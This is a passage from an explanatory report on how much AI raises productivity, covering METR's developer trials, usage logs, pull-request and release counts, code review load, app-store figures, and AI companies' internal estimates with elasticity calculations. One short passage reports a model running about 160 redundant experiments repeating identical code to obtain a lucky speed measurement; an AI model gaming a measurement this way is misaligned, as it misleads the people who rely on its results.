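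Asked the same question about each year, the median respondent estimated a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later. It roughly matches the speedup that programmers in METR's early-2025 trial believed they were getting from AI at the time, although AI was actually slowing them down.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. Their work may also differ from that of the other groups. METR weakly favors the view that its staff's estimates were more accurate.

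The survey offers few ways to check these beliefs, since METR could inspect public work by only two of the seven people who claimed tenfold gains. When METR asked what people would give up to keep using AI, the median answer was 29% of a month's salary, which is consistent with a substantial gain. But employers receive much of the extra value, so workers' answers could understate the gain. METR considers this evidence weak, partly because it used an AI model to estimate salaries.

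The wording of a survey matters as much as its size. When employees say that AI makes their company four times more productive, they could mean any of these things, as Redwood Research explains:

- AI is as useful as having everyone work four times faster at everything.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times longer without AI.

Redwood thinks making everyone four times faster would help much more than hiring four times as many people. The statement about last week's work describes uplift on new tasks, which can be high even if most of the extra work is trivial.

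In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a survey of the company's staff for its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that some informal polls at Anthropic gave figures as high as twelve times, but that METR dismissed such polls as very weak evidence.

METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about an employee's gains, because they may be less biased than the employee. But managers can be too optimistic as well. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived.

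### Trials, usage logs and output counts

Researchers have three main alternatives to asking people for their opinion. Each has its own typical errors.

| Method | What researchers compare | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Time on tasks with and without AI | Too low, if keen users and suitable tasks stay out |
| Survey | People's beliefs about their speed or value | Too high |
| Usage logs | Time spent working with AI and an estimate of the time without it | Too high |
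| Output counts | The amount of finished work before and after AI | Too high, if the extra work is worth less |

In a *randomised trial*, when people may use AI is decided at random, which makes it the best way to find out whether AI caused a difference in speed. But it works only if people are willing to work without AI. METR (2026) had this problem in a trial that began in August 2025. Its 57 programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

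Many programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and a growing number stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

A study can miss the whole productivity gain if a participant leaves out a single task. Suppose a programmer has five four-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. All six tasks take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, so AI makes the programmer about 1.8 times as fast. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the study, researchers will measure no gain.

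Agents also make it harder to record time. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR has considered shorter trials with better pay, and trials that assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it. The second design would give people less opportunity to hold back particular tasks, but keen AI users might refuse to join in even greater numbers.

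A low result from a trial like this is therefore weak evidence for Proposition A. Such a trial also doesn't measure value directly. The programmers chose their tasks knowing they might get to use AI, so some of the time they saved could have been on work that mattered little.

*Usage logs* have the opposite problem, since they cover only the work for which people chose AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR estimated the time the staff spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

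By this method, AI made the seven people between about 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on their real gain, partly because they leave out meetings and other work done without AI. The language model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. It assumed an engineer with general experience, whereas staff usually work on things they are especially good at. When METR asked several staff about their speed on particular days, all gave lower figures than the model. Even the 13-fold gain is therefore not a clear counterexample to Proposition A.

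But logs can capture parallel work, which a trial with one task at a time will miss. The person with the highest figure averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. Running agents in parallel may increase output, although people may also use the additional agents for less important work.

The same selection can distort estimates for the whole economy. METR objects that Tamkin and McCrory apply the time savings from particular chatbot requests to all of people's tasks of the same general kind.

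*Output counts* measure finished work instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. The changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work on 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on 8% a year later.

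Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so if the estimates are right, these cases suggest that AI has a large effect. But for the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats the figures as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

Kwa shows how one could estimate value from the amount of code produced. Suppose people spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they will have moved much of their time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved time towards coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the increase.

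| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row, unlike in the earlier table for tasks that became a hundred times faster. Kwa therefore prefers to start from output rather than speed, since output also reflects how people chose to spend their time. The close agreement is partly luck, because the method is least sensitive to σ when output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

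The calculation assumes that new code is as good as old code. METR estimates that ten programmers in its early-2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and that about half of the new code might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5 times than eight times. With σ = 1, the uplift falls from 2.8 to about 1.6.

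Counting code can also miss gains in other work. If AI made all of that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

For a future survey, METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month and asking employers how much compensation they would want for the loss. An employer's answer would include both the trivial charts and the valuable new work, each at its worth to the company. It would still depend on how well the employer could judge the cost of a month without AI.

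## How much faster do programmers work with AI, and do they ship more software?

Researchers have used all of these methods to study programmers, who took up AI early and whose work leaves detailed records. The results are hard to compare. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that no simple answer holds across settings.

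The measured gain depends heavily on which stage of the work a study measures. Some researchers time programmers on a fixed task, which shows how fast they work. Others count lines of code, accepted changes or finished products, and the gain tends to be smaller the closer the measure is to software that people use.

### Trials of programmers' speed

In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a very basic web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as the programmer typed, took about 56% less time, making them 2.3 times as fast. In a later trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Cui and colleagues found a much smaller gain, which averaged 26% and went mostly to junior developers, according to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

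Neither kind of trial provides much evidence about experienced programmers doing their normal work. A small, self-contained exercise like the web server probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Trials in real companies avoid that problem, but they usually count output, which can rise because people write longer code or split one change into several.

METR designed its early-2025 trial to avoid both problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated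 coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested. They had defined the tasks in advance, so writing longer code could not make them seem more productive.

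Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and even after the trial and many hours of using AI, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. Yet the programmers were reasonably good at judging how long one task would take compared with another. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

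To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled what the programmers were doing in 84 hours of usable recordings. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the output, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI-written code.

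Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was often unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew more about. But the trial was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

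Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used it before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. METR paid $150 an hour both with and without AI, so any incentive to work slowly applied in both cases.

When the programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain, even though the work took longer.

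The trial is good evidence about the narrow case of experts using early-2025 AI on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the results to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### What changed in the second trial

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February 2026, METR reported that AI had reduced task times by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The table converts these figures into speeds, where 1 means AI made no difference.

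| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2 |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no effect. At the most favourable end of the interval, the returning programmers would be 1.6 times as fast with AI, which is below the range in Proposition A.

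But METR thinks its trial probably understates the gain, mainly because it often missed keen users and the tasks best suited to AI. Some programmers also abandoned tasks after learning they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks they had to do without it. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, working without AI looks faster than it is. Some programmers said AI changed the quality of the finished work, such as how many tests they wrote. Comparing times misses any such improvement.

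METR believes AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Judging by *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, METR had not run the trial again by mid-November 2026. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such agents, some field experiments found no significant change in accepted code, while others found a significant increase.

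METR staff's own sessions with Claude Code gave much higher figures, with speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures rest on a language model's guesses, which METR's *Exploratory Transcript Analysis for Estimating Time Savings from Coding Agents* (2026) compares with 34 human estimates. The guesses were usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimates. An error of that size could make a twofold gain look fourfold, but it could hardly make no gain look hundredfold.

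The trial left out many of the tasks AI helps with most, and the session records don't include any work people did without the agent. Most of the range in Proposition A falls between the two results, so neither is a precise test of it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A trial of separate tasks also can't show what happens when a whole company reorganises its work around AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer that were merged (accepted into the company's code). The company set no limit on spending for AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

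The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each person's output with that person's earlier output, then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. By this measure, output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times its old level by April 2026.

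Even this figure is uncertain, because people who get a lot done also produce more code with AI, so high output may partly explain heavy use. The researchers also tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. These gave an average increase of 14 to 18%, which could be due to chance. The researchers think both estimates are too low, because the methods attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

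The researchers also could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. As a check, they applied their method to a made-up model release in August 2025 and found as large an effect as for the real releases.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones in AI-written code. So the developers probably produced more, but the value of what they produced is unknown.

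Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

AI helped most with newer code. Adopting it raised output by an average of 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, where the effect could be due to chance. This fits METR's early-2025 result, since the programmers in that trial worked on old and complex projects. However, the company's newer code also used more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

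Findings differ on whether experienced programmers gain more from AI. Cui and colleagues found that the gains went mostly to juniors. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between levels of seniority, apart from a larger gain for managers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain going to experienced users. The findings may differ partly because "experience" can mean either general skill, which helps people spot bad AI output, or long familiarity with a particular project, which leaves AI less to add.

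### Who reviewed all the extra code?

Before a company merges a pull request, another developer normally checks it for mistakes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
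|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that drew a written human comment, a sign of careful review, grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers. AI wrote most of the additional code and did most of the additional reviewing.

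One would expect this if human review were a bottleneck, but it also shows how a company can get around that bottleneck. If the company had required written human comments on the same share of pull requests as before, its reviewers would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did. Instead, it relied on automated review for much of the work.

Whether that was a real gain depends on how many mistakes got through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best solution, and code that is hard to understand or maintain may not cause trouble until years later.

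*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention here too, although AI's wordier code would also reduce comments per line.

In a survey and interviews with developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for code review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with it. The interviews suggest that people may turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review, so a simple comparison of people who use AI reviewers with people who don't can't show how much the tools help.

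### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang tried to measure how much of the gain in coding from AI leads to more finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They compared three kinds of AI: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work while the developer supervises; and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

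The table shows how much each kind of tool increased different measures of output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted it. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
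| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

With AI, programmers produce 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Lines of code are the only measure that increased by more than an order of magnitude, and they are the worst guide to value, since AI often uses more lines for the same job. Commits and pull requests, at 2.8 and 2.5 times, fall within the range in Proposition A, and releases fall below it.

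The last column adds up the gains from the other three, but those gains come partly from different people. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022, while the agent users adopted theirs in 2025. No single group of developers had its output measured before and after getting all three.

The figures are also averages of each person's percentage gain, so people who write little code count as much as people who write a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. In the study, supervised agents increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The total amount of code therefore probably increased by less than the percentages in the table.

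Developers were not assigned tools at random, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They did not use developers from the same year because many might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. A tool could still look more useful than it is if people adopt it just as they start a busy period.

To test for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, commits rose by a lasting 23%, and Docker may have caused some of that increase. Commits rose 109% after people adopted supervised agents, which is too much for the bias to explain most of it.

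The evidence on releases is weaker. Most developers never make one, so the estimates cover only those who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but the estimates for two other agents were close to zero. The number of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. If each now contains more new features, the amount of finished software could have grown considerably more than the number of releases.

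### How tight is the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor A, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output there rises by:

[θ · A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution. θ (theta) measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the previous one. The values that best match the results for autocomplete are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives:

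[0.75 · A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Suppose AI could write unlimited code. A^(−3) then shrinks to zero, and the number of finished files rises by at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59 times. Putting 1.59 back into the formula gives the limit for commits, and so on:

| Stage | Largest possible gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|
| Files | 1.59 times |
| Commits | 1.32 times |
| Pull requests | 1.20 times |
| Projects | 1.14 times |
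| Releases | 1.09 times |

In this model, even an infinite supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents increased them by 20%, so they must also have helped with later stages, or people must have moved some of their time there. Agents that work alone also raised pull requests by much more than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code, which is unsurprising because they open pull requests themselves.

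The limit is so low because the formula keeps the time people spend on each stage fixed. Suppose coding had taken three-quarters of someone's time and now took none. If they spent all of that time on the next stage, they could put four times as much effort into it, and the limit for that stage would rise from 1.59 to about 6.3 times. A low σ therefore doesn't keep gains small by itself, because they also depend on how easily people can switch from writing code to the work that follows.

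The model is also very simple. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit the results and assumed that neither changes from stage to stage. They call the exercise suggestive and do not claim to have measured how software production works.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that programmers use AI to write a lot of code they would otherwise have skipped, such as the charts and personal apps that METR calls Cadillac tasks. Much of this code may never have been meant for release, in which case gains would shrink from one stage to the next even if nobody was waiting for a reviewer. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving some teams more reviewers and seeing whether they release more software, but neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues did this.

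### Code that works but does not fit

Even code that passes its tests may not be ready to join a larger program. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI tries to fix real problems in open-source software and the results are checked automatically. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, without telling them who or what had written each one.

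The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing AI's approval rates by 0.68. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

Some of the code failed to solve the problem, and some solved it but broke something else in the project. Other code worked but was badly written or did not follow the project's rules. In preliminary work with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Becker and colleagues had similarly found that agents often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or important tests.

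These faults may be fairly easy to correct. Each AI model had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and more recent ones may do better. But the results show why automated tests alone can't fully replace human review, and why a model with a high benchmark score can produce only a small gain in finished work.

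The same problem limits how far people can rely on one check at the end of a long chain of AI work. If half of the changes that pass the tests still need correcting, someone has to review the changes carefully to find that half, because the tests have already caught the obvious failures.

### More apps, but no more use

When developers release more software, people may not use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in several online stores and added up how much use each month's new programs got in their first three months. They estimated use from the number of ratings in Apple's store and the number of downloads in the Google and Chrome stores.

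| Store | New programs per month before | New programs per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |

Total early use did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

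One explanation is that the extra apps are not very good, because AI has made it easier to write an app but not to design, test and improve one. Another is that people have limited time and find new apps through search results and recommendations, which can't promote everything, so even excellent apps could fail to find users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. Better AI might help if the first is right, because it might learn to design better apps, but it would not give people more time to use them.

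The researchers also cannot show that AI caused the increase in new apps, because they compared totals before and after agents became common, without a comparison group of stores that AI did not affect. The timing of the increase in Apple's store fits the spread of agents well, but growth in Chrome extensions began to speed up in 2024, before agents became common. A fourth marketplace, SourceForge, had no increase in new programs.

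The new software could still be valuable overall despite low use in these stores. Companies write a great deal of software for their own staff, and it never appears in a public store. A program that saves one office several hours a week could be worth more than an app with thousands of downloads, but neither the GitHub releases nor the store figures would include it.

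## How much more do researchers at AI companies produce with AI?

One would expect the largest gains at AI companies, because their staff get new models before anyone else, use them heavily and spend much of their time writing code. They also build many internal tools, which don't appear in counts of app downloads. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own research staff in 2026.

### Eight times the code, four times the output

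By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace all the code Claude writes, and the code not attributed to Claude includes some that other software generates automatically.

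Engineers who write only a fifth of the code themselves are not necessarily five times as productive, because they never spent all their time writing code and now spend some of it directing Claude and reading the results. Redwood Research points out that, depending on how one counts the work, AI could do 90% of it and still be far less useful than making the staff ten times faster.

The amount of code per person is more informative. It stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and then, by Kwa's account, rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic's essay applies the eightfold figure to the "typical engineer", but Kwa notes that it is an average, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the rise. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines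 of code measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

The staff's own estimate is lower. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams answered a poll, which METR says was run on Slack. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In an earlier internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, though the two surveys may not be directly comparable.

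The March question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on even without AI. If people answered it as worded, the fourfold figure is close to their uplift on old tasks, and their uplift in value should be at least as large. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now that they have AI. In that case, four is closer to an upper limit on their uplift in value.

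Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties and METR has found that programmers overestimate their gains. Anthropic still thinks it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

Some of the most striking examples involve work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But like METR's Cadillac tasks, the fixes were probably worth less than four years of a person's time.

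Anthropic also looked into early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. According to the company's April system card, the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had not made an apparent discovery itself but had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people had underrated.

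### Why are agent hours not output?

OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI, not how much they produce. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that someone in its research organisation worked. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

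Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 agent-days as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. But an agent's running time is an input, and it includes failed attempts, work of little value and time spent watching a training run.

Suppose a researcher works eight hours while her agents run for a total of 24.8 hours. If each agent hour were worth an hour of her own work and took none of her attention, her output would rise by a factor of 4.1. Now suppose that half the agent time achieves nothing, that the other half is worth half as much per hour as her own work, and that she spends three hours directing and checking the agents. Her day is then worth:

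5 + (24.8 × ½ × ½) = 11.2 hours

Her gain is only 1.4 times, with exactly the same agent runtime.

Runtime can also understate output, because an agent may work much faster than a person. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. Each agent hour therefore replaced eight to twelve hours of human work.

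Spending is also an input. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer per month in April 2026. The median OpenAI researcher would use that much in less than a day and a half. But OpenAI doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, so usage of $600 a day per researcher doesn't imply that the company expects at least that much value in return, as it presumably would if OpenAI paid that amount to an outside supplier.

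The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of output. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the computing power available to researchers also grew significantly over that period, and OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from that of AI.

More experiments don't always produce more knowledge either, so counting them can overstate productivity. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement.

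Indirect evidence also suggests that agents save researchers' time. Fewer people at OpenAI now post in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because attendance fell. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it doesn't estimate by how much and expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity.

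### What do agents still leave to researchers?

One Anthropic employee wrote that people have the ideas, while the models implement, test and evaluate them an order of magnitude faster than before. If so, the overall gain depends on how much work people still have to do before and after those steps.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning.

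At Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and changes in the tasks people chose may have affected the rate. Still, such a large rise suggests that people need to intervene much less than they did.

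Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A judge model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. In November 2025, the judge rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure was 64%.

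The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the choices were easy to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model might therefore help a researcher avoid some mistakes, but a researcher who always followed its advice would also give up many good moves.

When Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. Staff said the model was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, checking its work and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In a later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated that model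 well below its human researchers and engineers.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

If AI speeds up coding much more than the rest of research, how much more research does eight times as much code represent? Kwa starts by assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. If σ = 1, research output depends on code and other work like this:

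research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Kwa then assumes that code rises eightfold and that the amount of other work stays the same:

8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The assumption about other work is cautious, because AI also helps with reading, writing and analysis. The assumption that coding took half of people's time matters more. If coding took 30%, the same calculation gives an uplift of 1.9, and if it took 70%, 4.3. Kwa is very unsure of this share but keeps it at one-half throughout.

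For other values of σ, we have to work out how people would divide their time. Let β be the share of time spent coding before AI, s the share afterwards, and g the speed-up in coding per hour. The amount of code rises by a factor M, which depends on both the speed-up and the change in time:

M = g · s/β

If people divide their time so as to produce the most research, the new share is:

s = β · g^(σ−1) / [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]

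The expression in square brackets also appears in the constant-elasticity formula for uplift, where it equals U^(σ−1). Substituting this into the first equation gives:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We know M is 8, so we can find g and U for any value of σ. This is how Kwa gets an uplift close to 2.8 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. A low σ makes extra code less valuable but implies a larger speed-up in coding, and the two effects almost cancel.

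How well they cancel depends on M. When σ is close to 1, the change in ln U is approximately:

β(1 − β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, which means that M is about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the uplift by about 2% on this approximation, or 3% exactly. Kwa's equation gives these results for other increases in code, again with β = 0.5:

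| Increase in code | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 times | 3.8 | 10 | 26 |

For modest increases in code, σ hardly affects the estimated uplift. But if people produced a hundred times as much code, the uplift could be anywhere from about 4 to 26, depending on σ. With this method, estimating today's gain therefore doesn't require knowing how replaceable the slow parts of research are, but estimating gains of orders of magnitude does.

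The eightfold figure also suggests a lower bound on σ. At σ = 0, code and other work have to rise together, so researchers who spent half their time on each could at most double their code. At σ = 0.3, producing eight times as much code would require coding to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of their time. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. If he is right, unlimited code could raise these researchers' output at least fourfold, above the strict Amdahl limit of two.

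This conclusion depends on people using their time well. Kwa infers that code must substitute fairly well for other work, because otherwise people would not waste their time writing so much of it. In the online discussion of the analysis, one commenter argued that you could just as well start from the assumption that code isn't such a good substitute and conclude that people write too much of it.

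### What if much of the new code is worth less?

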